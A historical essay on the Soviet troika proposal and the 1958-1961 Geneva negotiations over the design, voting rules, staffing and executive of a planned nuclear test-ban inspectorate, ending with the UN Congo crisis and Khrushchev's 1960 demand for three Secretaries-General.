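# Khrushchev's troika proposal and the struggle to control an international inspectorate

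## The test-ban talks and the inspectorate they were meant to create

The troika proposal was a Soviet demand that international bodies be run by three officials who could act only if they all agreed: one from the Western states, one from the Soviet bloc and one from the uncommitted states, those allied with neither the United States nor the Soviet Union. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet premier, first made the demand in September 1960, when he called for three officials to replace the Secretary-General of the United Nations. In March 1961 his negotiators at Geneva asked for the same arrangement at the head of a planned inspectorate, the international staff who would check whether states were keeping a ban on nuclear tests. By then American, British and Soviet diplomats had spent more than two years designing the inspectorate. It was never created, but its planned powers were large enough that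 who ran it mattered a great deal.

### Why the talks opened

Pressure for a ban came from fallout, the radioactive debris that a nuclear explosion throws into the air. In March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen device at Bikini atoll in the Pacific with nearly twice the force its designers expected, and the fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon. According to *Limited Test Ban Treaty*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists, the Soviet Union first included an end to testing in its disarmament proposals in May 1955. Western governments replied that nobody could enforce such a ban without inspection, and that it should come only with other arms control measures.

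In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was stopping its tests. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes the heavy political pressure this put on Washington. President Eisenhower and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, agreed with Khrushchev that scientists should first study whether anyone could police a ban. The scientists finished on 21 August. The next day Eisenhower offered to open negotiations on 31 October and suspend American tests for a year from that date.

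Eisenhower's government was divided about the offer. Jacobson and Stein (1966), in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, the fullest study of the talks, report that the State Department wanted to lead, partly to satisfy public opinion and partly to find out what Moscow intended. The Central Intelligence Agency favoured anything that might make Soviet society more open. The Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission, which built the weapons, thought that a test ban alone would endanger American security. At their insistence, Eisenhower made any extension of the suspension depend on a working inspection system and on progress in other fields of disarmament. Khrushchev attacked these conditions but accepted the date. The Western powers agreed to his request to hold the talks in Geneva instead of New York, but refused to limit them to two or three weeks. Jacobson and Stein think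 he hoped a test ban would lead to a ban on using nuclear weapons, which would have removed the American advantage in them.

Both sides tested heavily right up to the start of the conference. The United States fired its final shot shortly before midnight on 30 October, and the Soviet Union continued its series for a few days after the conference opened. After that, none of the three powers tested again until September 1961.

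### What the experts recommended

At the scientists' meeting, known as the Conference of Experts, delegations from four Western and four Eastern-bloc countries agreed on four ways of detecting an explosion: pressure waves in air or water, the radio pulse, radioactive debris, and tremors in the ground. A test in the open air can leave several of these traces, but a test deep underground leaves only the tremor at a distance. The number of control posts (fixed stations with seismic and other instruments) needed worldwide therefore depended on seismology.

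The two sides began far apart on the number of posts. Two American physicists calculated that about 650 would be needed to identify 90 percent of underground explosions of one kiloton, the force of a thousand tons of TNT. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110, which by Western estimates would identify only half of the explosions of five kilotons. They settled on a plan that the British scientist William Penney had presented, which took five kilotons as its practical standard. It called for 160 to 170 posts on land and about ten more on ships, with some 30 technical staff at each. Posts would stand about 1,000 kilometres apart in earthquake-prone areas and farther apart elsewhere. According to a news report of 30 August 1958 in Papers Past, a New Zealand newspaper archive, 37 posts would be in Asia, 24 in North America, 60 on islands, and the rest on the other continents. Herbert Scoville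 wrote in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an account of the conference that the CIA later declassified, that 15 to 20 posts would have been on Soviet soil, which he considered a major political concession by Moscow.

Even this network would have left some tremors unexplained. An underground explosion pushes rock outward on every side, so the first movement to reach a seismograph in any direction is a push. In an earthquake, masses of rock slip past one another, and the first movement is a push in some directions and a pull in others. A clear record of a pull therefore rules out an explosion. But the first movement is the faintest part of the signal, and the Western scientists wanted to see it clearly at five stations before they would trust it. Background noise would hide it in small or distant tremors. The experts estimated that 20 to 100 earthquakes a year, worldwide, would look no different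 from a deep explosion of about five kilotons. At one kiloton, the system could identify only a small percentage of earthquakes as natural.

Scoville described a further limit of the method. Seismic records could show that an event was an earthquake but could not prove that it was an explosion, because a government caught testing underground could always claim that there had been an earthquake. Inspectors therefore had to visit the site. They would search for recently used mine shafts and tunnels, excavations, and the vehicles and instruments that a test requires. As a last resort, they might drill many hundreds of feet for a sample of radioactive rock.

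The experts' report barely addressed who would send the inspectors. It stated that "the international control organ can send an inspection group" to the site of a suspicious event. Burr and Montford note that it did not specify who would work at the posts or how the organization would decide that an inspection was necessary. The Western scientists had blocked one Soviet attempt to discuss staffing on the grounds that it was "political" rather than technical, so the matter passed to the diplomats.

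### The inspection quota

In January 1959 the United States presented measurements from its latest underground tests, which suggested that explosions produced weaker tremors than the experts had assumed. If so, many more earthquakes would resemble a test. Jacobson and Stein calculate that, under the rules the Western powers had proposed a few weeks earlier, the likely number of on-site inspections worldwide would have risen from between 20 and 100 a year to more than 1,500. The American interpretation of the data later proved too pessimistic, but it meant that the Soviet Union would have to open its territory far more widely than it had expected the previous summer.

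The Soviet scientist Yevgeny Fedorov, who had led his country's delegation at the Conference of Experts, suggested a way round this. He told the British negotiator David Ormsby-Gore privately that Moscow would find a treaty easier to accept if it knew in advance how many inspections to expect each year. Macmillan took the idea to Khrushchev in Moscow in late February and early March 1959, and in April Khrushchev adopted it as his own proposal. Each side could inspect the other's territory a fixed number of times a year. When instruments registered a suspicious event that met agreed criteria, the other side could request an inspection and a team would go without a vote. Macmillan, explaining the scheme to Eisenhower, a keen golfer, compared it to a bisque, a free stroke that a player may take at any hole.

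The quota capped foreign visits to the Soviet Union and gave the West inspections that no one could veto individually, but the two sides still had to agree on the number. The United States wanted to base it on the number of tremors. In February 1960 it proposed a treaty that would exempt underground tests below seismic magnitude 4.75, and it offered two formulas for inspecting a share of the events above that threshold. Either formula meant about 20 visits a year in the Soviet Union. Soviet negotiators rejected any percentage. They treated the quota as a matter for political negotiation and argued that the possibility of a visit would be enough to deter cheating. On 26 July 1960 they finally proposed a quota of three. Khrushchev told President Kennedy in June 1961 that anything more would be espionage.

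The difference between twenty visits and three mattered more or less depending on the number of doubtful tremors. The usual estimate at the time was 60 to 100 a year in the Soviet Union above magnitude 4.75. Twenty visits would have covered between a fifth and a third of these, and three visits no more than one in twenty. Later American research cut the estimate to between 10 and 15. On that count, twenty visits would have exceeded the number of tremors, while three would have covered at least a fifth, roughly the share the Americans had set out to obtain. This comparison slightly favours the Soviet offer, since Moscow meant its three visits to cover weaker tremors as well. Still, neither government yet knew the technical basis for the number they were arguing over.

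### The planned organization

By August 1959 the three negotiating powers, which the draft treaty called the Original Parties, had agreed on the main parts of a Control Organization with its headquarters in Vienna. Most of the detail came from the Western blueprint.

The broadest body would be a conference of all the states that joined the treaty. It would meet once a year, approve the budget, consider reports and elect some members of the smaller council. It could discuss anything within the scope of the treaty but could decide little.

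The real authority lay with the council, called the Control Commission. It would have seven members: the three Original Parties, which held permanent seats, and four states elected by the conference. The Western powers designed it to be able to meet at any time, on the model of the UN Security Council. The Commission would supervise the whole system, appoint the chief executive and, in the Western version, prepare findings on whether a state had broken the treaty. The negotiators still disagreed about which states should fill the four elected seats and which decisions should need the consent of all three Original Parties.

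The Administrator, a single chief executive under the Commission, would run the system from day to day. The first Soviet drafts contained no such officer, though Moscow later accepted one in principle. In the Western design, most of the system would run on fixed criteria, so the Administrator would oversee inspections but would not be free to choose when to order them.

The posts would send their readings to the headquarters, which would have a centre for analysing data, a radiochemical laboratory and an inspection office. Aircraft would collect air samples. Inspection teams would go out when the records left an event unexplained. Under the Western draft treaty of April 1961, a team would normally have 200 square kilometres to search, or 500 in certain cases.

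The Western plan called for 61 people at each post, made up of 32 specialists (the experts had recommended about 30), 8 communications staff, and 21 administrative and supporting staff. The 160 to 170 land posts would therefore have needed between 9,760 and 10,370 people, not counting staff for ships, inspection teams and the headquarters. Jacobson and Stein note that the UN Secretariat had somewhat more than 4,000. They add that the Western plan would have given the organization greater powers over the Original Parties than any existing international body had. It could have ordered an investigation on a superpower's territory against that government's wishes.

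### Three levels of control

A government that wanted to limit an international inspectorate, or use it for its own ends, could try to do so through the council that decides, the executive that acts or the staff who observe. The handling of a single tremor of uncertain origin shows how these three levels connect.

The staff at the posts handle the evidence, and a technician can make the record of an explosion look like that of an earthquake by reversing a few wires on a seismograph so that a push appears as a pull. The Western scientists therefore would not rely on stations where every employee came from the country under suspicion. The nationality of inspectors also matters, because a team finds only what its members are able and willing to look for.

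The executive must then act on the records. However exact the criteria, someone has to read the data, declare that an event qualifies, assemble a team and get it to the site. An executive who hesitates can do almost as much damage as one who refuses. The Administrator would also have been involved in seemingly routine matters, such as supplying the posts and keeping them running.

The council makes the final decision on what the evidence means, and if the treaty requires a vote before a team sets out, it also decides whether to inspect. A veto in the council could stop an inspection or block a finding that a state had cheated.

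A government can make up for losing control at one level of an inspectorate by keeping it at another. It loses little by giving up its veto in the council if its own nationals run the posts on its territory, or if its own official must consent to everything the executive does. Until 1961, the hardest bargaining over the Control Organization was about votes in the Commission and the staffing of posts and teams. In March 1961, the Soviet Union extended the dispute to the executive by proposing an Administrative Council of three administrators who would have to agree.

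### Chronology, 1958 to 1963

- **1 July to 21 August 1958.** The Conference of Experts designs a detection network.
- **31 October 1958.** The three powers open test-ban talks at Geneva.
- **23 April 1959.** Khrushchev takes up the idea of an annual inspection quota.
- **11 February 1960.** The United States proposes a partial ban with about 20 inspections a year in the Soviet Union.
- **May 1960.** Soviet forces shoot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the Paris summit collapses.
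- **26 July 1960.** The Soviet Union offers 3 inspections.
- **September 1960.** Khrushchev demands three officials in place of the UN Secretary-General.
- **21 March 1961.** The Soviet delegation at Geneva proposes the Administrative Council.
- **1 September 1961.** The Soviet Union resumes nuclear testing; the United States follows two weeks later.
- **28 November 1961.** The Soviet Union proposes a ban that each state would monitor with its own instruments, with no inspectorate.
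- **29 January 1962.** The Geneva conference adjourns for good.
- **19 December 1962.** Khrushchev writes to Kennedy accepting inspections again; the Arms Control Association gives his limit as two or three a year.
- **1 April 1963.** The United States and Britain propose seven, according to an official American history at the LBJ Presidential Library (2025).
- **5 August 1963.** The three powers sign a treaty in Moscow that bans tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It leaves underground testing lawful and creates no inspectorate.

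## Geneva, 1958 to 1960: bargaining over seats, vetoes and staff

The Western and Soviet delegations came to Geneva with different ideas of what an inspectorate was. Western diplomats wanted an international staff, loyal to no government, that would work by fixed rules or, failing that, by majority vote. The chief Soviet delegate, Semyon Tsarapkin, wanted two adversaries to watch each other. Under the Soviet plan, he kept telling his Western colleagues, you will control us and we will control you. He used "control" as the French do, to mean gathering information. Jacobson and Stein remark that the plan came close to legalising some kinds of intelligence work by mutual consent.

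Experience at the United Nations did much to shape both positions. The Western powers had seen the Cold War deadlock the Security Council and did not want another body that one member could paralyse. The Soviet Union had been in a permanent minority in the UN's early years. It had then watched business move from the Council, where it had a veto, to the General Assembly, where it had none, while the Secretary-General took on duties far beyond what the founders had planned. Both sides also argued over the Control Organization's clauses with later disarmament bodies in mind, because they expected it to become a precedent.

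### The veto list

In December 1958 Tsarapkin accepted a British suggestion for a Control Commission of seven states, provided that the three permanent members agreed on all major issues. The Western delegates had already conceded that some decisions would need unanimity among the Original Parties, but had not said which. On 30 January 1959 Tsarapkin submitted his own list of seven kinds of decision, each of which would need four of the seven votes, including those of all three Original Parties, so any one of the three could veto it. Only procedural matters would be decided by a simple majority. He defended this veto as his government defended its veto in the Security Council, arguing that it would secure the cooperation of the great powers.

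The list ran from amendments of the treaty down to the hiring and dismissal of auxiliary staff. For the West, the worst item was the one on inspections, which covered both the decision to send a team and any action on its findings. In April 1959 Eisenhower wrote to Khrushchev that a ban on all tests would require Moscow to change its position on the veto. If Moscow refused, he offered a ban on atmospheric tests alone. On 24 June Ormsby-Gore, answering questions in the House of Commons, still named the veto first among the main issues dividing the conference, ahead of the inspection of suspicious events and the staffing of control posts. His answer is in Hansard, *HC Deb 24 June 1959 vol 607 cc1176-7* (1959).

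Western negotiators shortened the list in two ways. Sometimes they accepted that a decision needed unanimity but moved the requirement out of the Commission's voting rules and into the article on that subject. In other cases they settled the matter in the treaty itself, which left nothing to vote on. Recruitment of auxiliary staff came off the list this way once the West agreed that all such staff would be citizens of the host country. In late July a British minister reported progress in eliminating the vetoes, with finance still unresolved, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 29 July 1959 vol 610 cc79-80W* (1959). The table shows where the negotiations stood on 25 November 1959.

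| Decision on the Soviet list | Position by 25 November 1959 |
|---|---|
| Amending the treaty and its annexes | The Soviet Union dropped the item. Amendments would need ratification by two-thirds of the parties, including all three Original Parties. |
| Accusing a state of a violation | The Soviet Union dropped the item after the West agreed that the Control Organization itself would make no accusations. |
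| Appointing the Administrator, defining his powers, and recruiting senior technical staff, controllers and inspection groups | The West agreed that the appointment would need the consent of all three Original Parties and that only an amendment could change his powers. The Soviet Union offered to drop the rest if the West accepted its distribution of staff. |
| Sending an inspection group and acting on its results | The Soviet Union offered to drop the item if the West accepted an annual quota of inspections. |
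| Changing detection methods and equipment | The Soviet Union dropped the item, because an annex would specify the equipment and any change would count as an amendment. |
| Choosing sites for control posts and routes for aircraft | The West agreed that the host government must consent, but a government that refused a proposal would have to offer an acceptable alternative. The Soviet Union accepted this duty for sites and refused it for flights. |
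| Budget, finance, administration and auxiliary staff | The Soviet Union dropped the part on auxiliary staff. The two sides still disagreed about the budget. |

Much of the veto remained in other forms. Moscow could still have blocked an amendment, a new kind of instrument or the appointment of an Administrator it disliked. In return for the removal of the item on accusations, the West also gave up its plan for the Commission to prepare findings on violations. Each government would have had to draw its own conclusion from the evidence, and its remedy would have been to withdraw, which an article adopted in March 1959 allowed if other parties were not observing the treaty. The West's real gain was over sites for control posts, because a government could reject one location but could not keep refusing without naming another.

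The budget was harder to settle by either method. A treaty could fix the location of a station or the type of a seismograph once, but the organization would need money every year, in amounts nobody could write into the text in advance. Soviet negotiators argued that the cost would be so large that all three Original Parties should have to approve it. Western negotiators replied that any of the three could then halt the whole system by refusing to pay for it. They proposed a two-thirds majority in the Commission, followed by a simple majority in the conference of all member states.

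On 14 December 1959 Tsarapkin said the Soviet Union would accept the two-thirds rule for the budget if the West accepted the Soviet plan for dividing the seats on the Commission. He also required that the treaty state what share each Original Party would pay, and that the Commission vote on every section of the budget as well as on the total.

### Seven seats

Two of the three permanent members were Western, and in public sessions at Geneva the British and American delegations rarely differed. The two sides argued over the four elected members, who would serve two-year terms. The West suggested one Western ally, one Soviet ally and two uncommitted states, giving the Commission three Western, two Eastern and two uncommitted members, or 3-2-2. The Soviet Union wanted one Western ally, two Soviet allies and one uncommitted state, or 3-3-1.

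Tsarapkin argued that, because the West held two of the three permanent seats, only an extra Eastern seat among the elected members could bring parity to the Commission. The Western delegates replied that the Commission should reflect how the world's states were aligned, and that a 3-3-1 split would put too much of the burden of deciding on one uncommitted country.

When all seven members vote, an ordinary decision needs four votes. If each bloc votes together, the West needs one uncommitted state to join it under 3-2-2, and the East needs both. If each uncommitted state were equally likely to side with either bloc, the West would win three contested votes in four. Under 3-3-1, each bloc has three votes, so the lone uncommitted state decides every contested vote and each bloc could expect to win half. The Western warning about the burden on that state was correct, and so was the Soviet complaint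 that 3-2-2 favoured the West. Jacobson and Stein conclude that each side was trying to get as much influence as it could.

A two-thirds majority of the seven members required five votes, so blocking a decision took three. Under 3-2-2 the West could have blocked a budget alone, while the East would have needed an uncommitted state's help. The West could also have passed a budget over Eastern objections by winning both uncommitted votes. The East could not have passed one without a Western vote, because it and the uncommitted states had only four votes between them. Under 3-3-1 either bloc could have blocked a budget, even if the uncommitted state sided with the other.

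This is why Tsarapkin tied the seats to the money. Western negotiators pointed out at once that his package would have replaced a veto the Soviet Union held alone with one it shared with two allies. The shared veto was a little weaker, because it depended on the allies voting with Moscow, but it was also more precise, because the bloc could reject single sections of the budget. It could approve the salaries at headquarters and refuse the money for inspection teams, without taking responsibility for closing down the organization.

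Neither side changed its position on the seats during 1960. The only new step came on 9 August, when the Western powers formally proposed the 3-2-2 division they had previously suggested.

The three Original Parties had already agreed how to choose a Commission for the opening period. Under an annex adopted on 30 November 1959, they would form a Preparatory Commission as soon as they signed the treaty and begin planning the installation of the system. Once the treaty was in force, they would add four other states by unanimous agreement. The enlarged body would do the work of the Control Commission until the conference elected a regular one, and the Administrator's work until he took office. The American delegate, James Wadsworth, thought it obvious that the choice of the four would have to be unanimous, but the Soviet delegation insisted on putting the word in the text. Moscow would therefore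 have had a veto over the Commission's membership in its first months, when it would have been installing the first stations and running the executive as well.

### Dividing the staff into thirds

Under the Soviet plan of December 1958, each control post would have been run by its host country. Its staff of up to thirty specialists and a few supporting workers would all have been citizens of that country. One or two control officers from the other side would have worked beside them. These officers would put their seals on the instruments, which they could check at any time, watch the technicians remove and process the records, and countersign each report to the Commission. If they disagreed with the head of the post, they could record their dissent. Under the Western plan, none of a post's 32 specialists could be a citizen of the host country.

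Western delegates argued that a local technician who saw signs of a secret test would have divided loyalties, and that nobody could count on him to put the Control Organization before his country. Tsarapkin answered that an international staff gave him no guarantee that Soviet citizens would get jobs from which they could really check on the West. He pointed out that Westerners predominated in the secretariats of the main international organizations. The first Soviet plan for staffing the posts included nobody from uncommitted countries. A British minister complained of this in a written answer in February 1959, and contrasted it with British proposals that would have included a considerable proportion of them (Hansard, *HC Deb 04 February 1959 vol 599 c72W*, 1959).

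Both sides supported their arguments with technical claims about how easily someone could muffle or forge a seismic signal. Wadsworth told the conference that nobody could make instruments tamperproof. At the same time, a panel of American scientists under Lloyd Berkner was recommending large numbers of unmanned stations to the US government, and these would be worthless without tamperproof instruments. Tsarapkin exploited this contradiction in the Western position. In Washington, the Atomic Energy Commission went further than Wadsworth and at one point maintained that no instrument operated by Soviet technicians could be considered reliable.

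The two sides nevertheless moved towards each other fairly quickly. In January 1959 the Soviet Union said it would accept more than two foreign controllers at a post, and it later suggested four or five. In May the West accepted a limited number of local citizens. In mid-July the Western delegations proposed dividing the specialists at every post into thirds, as they had already suggested for the headquarters. One third would come from the Soviet Union, one third from the United States and Britain, and one third from the other parties to the treaty.

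The dispute then narrowed to who would fill the last third of the jobs. At a control post with 36 specialists, slightly more than the Western plan provided but easier to divide, twelve would be Soviet, twelve American or British, and twelve from elsewhere. If the Administrator recruited all of the last twelve from countries allied with the West, the Western side would hold 24 jobs and the Soviet side 12. On 14 December 1959, in the same package that dealt with the budget, the Soviet Union accepted the division into thirds on condition that the last third was itself split equally among Western allies, Soviet allies and uncommitted states. Each alliance would then have 16 specialists, and the uncommitted states would have 4.

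The Western powers disliked the rigid rule. They said that some countries would not fit easily into any of the three groups, that alignments could change, and that the Administrator should be free to use his judgment. These were reasonable points about administration, but they did not answer the Soviet objection that nothing would stop an Administrator from giving the West two-thirds of the staff.

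In 1960 the West came close to conceding the substance of Moscow's demand. Under its draft staffing rules of 9 May, the Administrator was to take account of the "legitimate interests" of the Original Parties and, when the post was in some other country, to prefer local citizens for the last third. On 29 June the British delegation proposed that he fill the last third so as to keep an equal balance between Soviet interests and those of the United States and Britain. On a natural reading of that rule, the twelve remaining specialists in the example could have been split four, four and four, as Moscow wanted, or all twelve could have come from uncommitted countries. Either way, the two alliances would have had equal numbers, and there could not have been 24 Western specialists.

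The two sides still disagreed over whether the treaty should fix the numbers or an official should keep the balance. The Soviet delegation held to fixed numbers, and the talks on this point went no further. The two sides also took opposite positions on who should run each post. The West wanted to bar citizens of the host country from the job, while the Soviet Union wanted to reserve it for them.

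Negotiations over the composition of inspection teams took a different course. The Soviet delegation first proposed teams of local citizens, formed for each inspection and accompanied by a very small number of foreign control officers. It later proposed that teams inspecting the territory of an Original Party be half Soviet and half American or British. In May 1960 the Western powers suggested that Westerners inspect the Soviet Union and Soviet citizens inspect the West, with the host country entitled only to send observers. For inspections, at least, the Western governments had adopted Tsarapkin's principle that each side should check the other, though they still refused to let the inspected side sit on the team.

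A government would also have had some influence over individual staff members, whatever the proportions. In October 1960 the three powers adopted an annex on privileges and immunities that required the Administrator to tell a government in advance whom he intended to send to its territory. The government would have an "opportunity to comment" on the person. Jacobson and Stein think this was perhaps the most controversial point in the annex. All three delegations agreed that governments should seldom object. If a government believed that someone already posted to its territory had abused his privileges, it could ultimately insist on a replacement.

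Under the same annex, a government had to give its own citizens on the staff immunity for their official acts and access to foreign currency for their work. It could refuse them the other immunities, including the immunity from arrest that foreign staff would have at a control post. A Soviet technician who sent Vienna a record that was awkward for his government would have been legally protected for sending it but for little else. This strengthens the original Western worry about local staff, yet the clause was in the draft that the Americans had submitted. Jacobson and Stein suspect that the Americans included it with the United States Senate in mind.

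### The Administrator and his deputies

The Soviet Union agreed to the office of Administrator in December 1958, after obtaining Ormsby-Gore's assurance that the Administrator could not send inspectors to an unexplained underground event without a specific directive from the Commission. Over the next two years the three powers settled much of the job description. The Administrator would prepare the budget estimates and report to the Commission. He would take an international view of his task and represent neither side, which the negotiators took to mean that he would most likely come from an uncommitted country. All three Original Parties would have to consent to his appointment.

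The West and the Soviet Union could not agree on how closely the Commission should supervise the Administrator. The first American text made him responsible to the Commission in the performance of his duties. On 3 December 1959 the Soviet delegation proposed that he be "directly subordinated to it in all his acts". In January 1960 the West offered a compromise, under which he would carry out the Commission's policy directives under its supervision, but the Soviet Union never accepted it. The compromise would have let him decide how to carry out the directives from day to day, whereas the Soviet wording could have made him answer to seven governments for any of his acts.

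The same disagreement arose over each power the Western drafts gave the Administrator. He was to appoint his staff, choose sites for control posts and bases for inspection teams, and dispatch special flights and the teams themselves. Soviet negotiators tried to remove or restrict each of these powers. They had some reason to be wary of his power to dispatch teams. Western diplomats thought it was consistent with Ormsby-Gore's assurance, because they expected inspections to follow automatically from agreed criteria. But to a government that distrusted the Administrator, this power mattered most, and the drafts seemed to return it to him.

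Also on 3 December 1959, Tsarapkin proposed two deputy administrators, one from each side. They would help the Administrator in his daily work and be "entitled equally to participate in the preparation of questions for decision by the Administrator". Their constant presence, he said, could prevent friction between the Control Organization and the Original Parties. Western delegates saw this as an attempt to plant national representatives in an international staff and were at first reluctant to agree.

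They changed their minds because they wanted something in return. The Americans worried that the post of Administrator would fall vacant if the Original Parties could not agree on a successor, so they proposed that the incumbent stay until one was appointed. This reminded the Soviet delegation of Trygve Lie, the first UN Secretary-General. When the permanent members of the Security Council could not agree on his successor, the Western powers had extended his term over strong Soviet opposition. The American proposal would have made such an extension lawful in advance, and Moscow rejected it.

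In April 1960 the United States tried another way to ensure that someone was always in charge. It had already accepted one deputy, whose appointment would need the consent of the Original Parties. It now proposed three-year terms for both the Administrator and the deputy, except that the initial deputy would serve only two years, so that the two terms would never end together. On 21 June Tsarapkin accepted the staggered terms and raised his own request to three deputies: a first deputy from an uncommitted country, who could stand in for the Administrator, and one from each side. After some informal meetings the British delegate, Sir Michael Wright, suggested five deputies, subject to his government's approval. The first deputy would come from an uncommitted state, and the West and the Soviet side would have two each. The Soviet Union accepted on 5 July and the United States the next day.

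The negotiators expected the Administrator to come from an uncommitted state as well. The six senior officials would then have been two Westerners, two from the Soviet side and two from uncommitted countries. In July 1960, two months before Khrushchev's speech about the UN Secretariat, the three powers had therefore accepted equal representation of the three groups at the top of the executive. The deputies, however, would only have helped to prepare decisions. The Administrator would have made them, and the arrangement did not require him to get any deputy's agreement.

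The two sides still disagreed over how to appoint the deputies. The West wanted the Administrator to have some say in choosing them, and the Soviet Union wanted the Commission to choose all five. Under the Soviet method, an Administrator could have had to work every day with four people whom rival governments had picked.

### How much these disputes mattered by mid-1960

Jacobson and Stein conclude that by the middle of 1960 questions about the Control Organization were not the main obstacles to a treaty. So many compromises had already succeeded, they write, that it is hard to believe the negotiators could not have arranged more. Other disagreements at the time were certainly wide:

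- **Inspections.** The annual quota was still unsettled, at about 20 against 3.
- **The pause in small underground tests.** Both sides had accepted a voluntary moratorium on tests too weak for the treaty to cover, while scientists worked on better ways to detect them. The Soviet Union wanted it to last four or five years, and the West thought that too long. Western negotiators also wanted each power to be free to decide for itself when the moratorium ended, whereas Moscow said that no one should be released automatically.
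- **Control posts.** For the first phase of installation, the United States proposed 47 posts, 21 of them in the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union proposed 68, with 15 on its own territory. In November 1960 Tsarapkin added that no inspection could take place until this phase was complete, which he expected to take four years. The West wanted inspections to start after two.
- **Research explosions.** American scientists needed nuclear explosions to test their detection methods, and the Soviet Union demanded proof that these would not serve to develop weapons. In July 1960 the United States suggested that all three powers put old weapons into a common pool, where each could examine the others' devices. Tsarapkin said that his country planned no explosions and would contribute no weapons. The United States would not create the pool alone, so it postponed the explosions.

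*Geneva Test Ban Negotiations* (1960), a White House briefing paper for Eisenhower's press conference of 24 August 1960, supports the ranking. It lists four key issues that governments needed to study during a recess: the inspection quota, the phasing of the control system, safeguards for the research programme and the composition of the Control Commission. Only the last is about the Control Organization. The veto and the staffing of control posts, two of Ormsby-Gore's three main issues fourteen months earlier, are not on the list. The paper was a prepared answer for reporters, so it is better evidence of what the White House was willing to call important than of its private priorities.

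The two sides also settled that question. In June 1960 Tsarapkin casually mentioned a Commission of eleven, with four Western, four Eastern and three uncommitted members. The Western delegations did not respond, but in 1961 they proposed the same division and Tsarapkin accepted it.

The judgment is less certain on the veto, because Jacobson and Stein treat the organization and the quota as separate problems, while the Soviet concessions linked them. Moscow had offered to give up its veto over inspections in return for a quota. The United States had accepted the idea, but the veto would remain until the two sides agreed on a number. The Soviet offers on recruitment and the budget also depended on the distribution of staff and on the seats. Three of the seven items on the January 1959 list could have come back if the bargaining failed.

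The dispute over the Administrator was narrower than the others, and another round of drafting might have settled it. But it concerned how far one official could act before going back to the governments that supervised him. When the conference recessed on 5 December 1960, the three powers had agreed on how many deputies he should have but still had no text defining his authority.

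## The United Nations, 1960 to 1962: the demand for three Secretaries-General

While the Geneva negotiators argued over what an Administrator could do without consulting governments again, the United Nations faced the same problem in the Congo, where the Secretary-General already commanded troops.

### The mandate in the Congo

Belgium gave the Congo independence on 30 June 1960. Within days the army, whose officers were all Belgian, mutinied. Belgian troops intervened, and Moïse Tshombe, the head of Katanga's provincial government, declared the province a separate state. According to the United Nations record for 23 September 1960, the Belgian foreign minister, Pierre Wigny, told the General Assembly that his country had acted to save lives and had then withdrawn its soldiers. Kwame Nkrumah, the president of Ghana, told the same meeting that Belgians were running Katanga and that Belgian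 troops kept Tshombe in power.

The Congo's president, Joseph Kasavubu, and its prime minister, Patrice Lumumba, asked the UN for help. On 13 July the Security Council authorised the Secretary-General, the Swedish diplomat Dag Hammarskjöld, to give their government military assistance, in consultation with it, until the government judged that its own forces could do their work. The Soviet Union could have vetoed this mandate but voted for it. Hammarskjöld (1961), in *The International Civil Servant in Law and in Fact*, a lecture at Oxford, quoted the mandate's key paragraph to show how little it had settled. The paragraph gave him no instructions about Katanga, and it was written on the assumption that the Congo would have one government for him to consult.

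In September 1960 the Congo's president, Joseph Kasavubu, dismissed his prime minister, Patrice Lumumba, who refused to go. An army colonel, Joseph Mobutu, then took power. UN commanders took control of the airfield and the radio station in the capital, Leopoldville. They closed the station to every faction, which was formally equal treatment but did the most harm to the faction that most needed to broadcast. Ghana's president, Kwame Nkrumah, had sent soldiers at Lumumba's request, and he complained that the UN had used them to keep Lumumba off his own radio station.

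Nkrumah thought the law was clear, since Kasavubu and Lumumba both held office under the constitution. He said the UN could not keep order while staying neutral between the legal authorities and people who broke the law. Khrushchev went further and argued that the UN force should have driven out the Belgians and enabled the Congolese parliament and Lumumba's government to work. He said Hammarskjöld had instead obstructed Lumumba and so sided with the colonial powers.

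Moscow could use its Security Council veto to block new resolutions, but not to cancel the July mandate. Withdrawing or narrowing that mandate would have taken another resolution, which the Western permanent members could have vetoed. As long as the Council disagreed, the old text stayed in force and Hammarskjöld had to decide what it meant, which gave him more freedom. He said at Oxford that members often saw in advance that no course of action would get a majority, and left the problem to him.

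In mid-September the Soviet Union vetoed a new resolution on the Congo. The question then went to an emergency session of the Assembly, where no state has a veto. At the session's closing meeting, which the United Nations (1960) record dates to the evening of 19 September, the Assembly asked Hammarskjöld to continue taking vigorous action. It also appealed to all states to send the Congo military assistance only through the UN, which covered direct Soviet aid to Lumumba. The veto was Moscow's strongest power, but it had failed to restrain a Secretary-General who already held a mandate. To do that, Moscow would need someone inside his office whose consent he needed.

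### Three officials in place of one

Khrushchev made his proposal to the Assembly on 23 September, four days after that meeting. He said that the Secretary-General alone directed the staff and interpreted and carried out the decisions of the Assembly and the Council. He wanted to abolish the office and give its work to three people, each representing one group of states: the members of the Western military alliances, the socialist states and the neutralist states. He did not mind what the new body was called. He also complained that the UN's staffing was one-sided, and he suggested moving its headquarters from New York to Switzerland, Austria or the Soviet Union.

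According to Khrushchev, the Western powers exploited the office by nominating candidates who suited them. He left out that the Security Council has to recommend a Secretary-General and that each permanent member can veto the recommendation. Moscow had accepted Hammarskjöld in 1953, but it had no hold over him once he had the job, as the founders of the UN had intended. Hammarskjöld pointed out in his lecture that they required the great powers to agree only on the selection itself, and that they rejected a three-year term because it might have made the Secretary-General less independent.

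Khrushchev did not set out a voting rule for the three officials in either of his main speeches, but on 23 September he promised a "definite guarantee" that the executive would not work to the detriment of any one group. Only a rule requiring all three to agree could have given Moscow that guarantee, because under majority voting the Western and uncommitted officials could have outvoted the Soviet one.

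Khrushchev returned to the subject on 3 October, and the United Nations (1960) record of that meeting contains his fullest public case. He said some people would object that three men would paralyse the executive. He answered that their task would be to take "wise decisions" that respected the interests of all three groups. Decisions that served only one group were unrealistic anyway, he said, since the Western powers could no longer impose them by force. This explained what the three officials ought to do and why they would have reasons to compromise, but not what would happen when they failed to.

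Khrushchev said in the speech that the Soviet Union and Mongolia were the only socialist states when the UN began in 1945. By 1960, he said, more than a billion of the world's three billion people lived in socialist countries and another billion in newly independent states that followed a neutral policy, but the structure of the UN had not changed. He asked how one man could take account of the socialist, neutral and Western groups. The Western powers would not trust a Secretary-General from a socialist country, he said, and he found that understandable, but he saw no reason why his own government should trust one of theirs.

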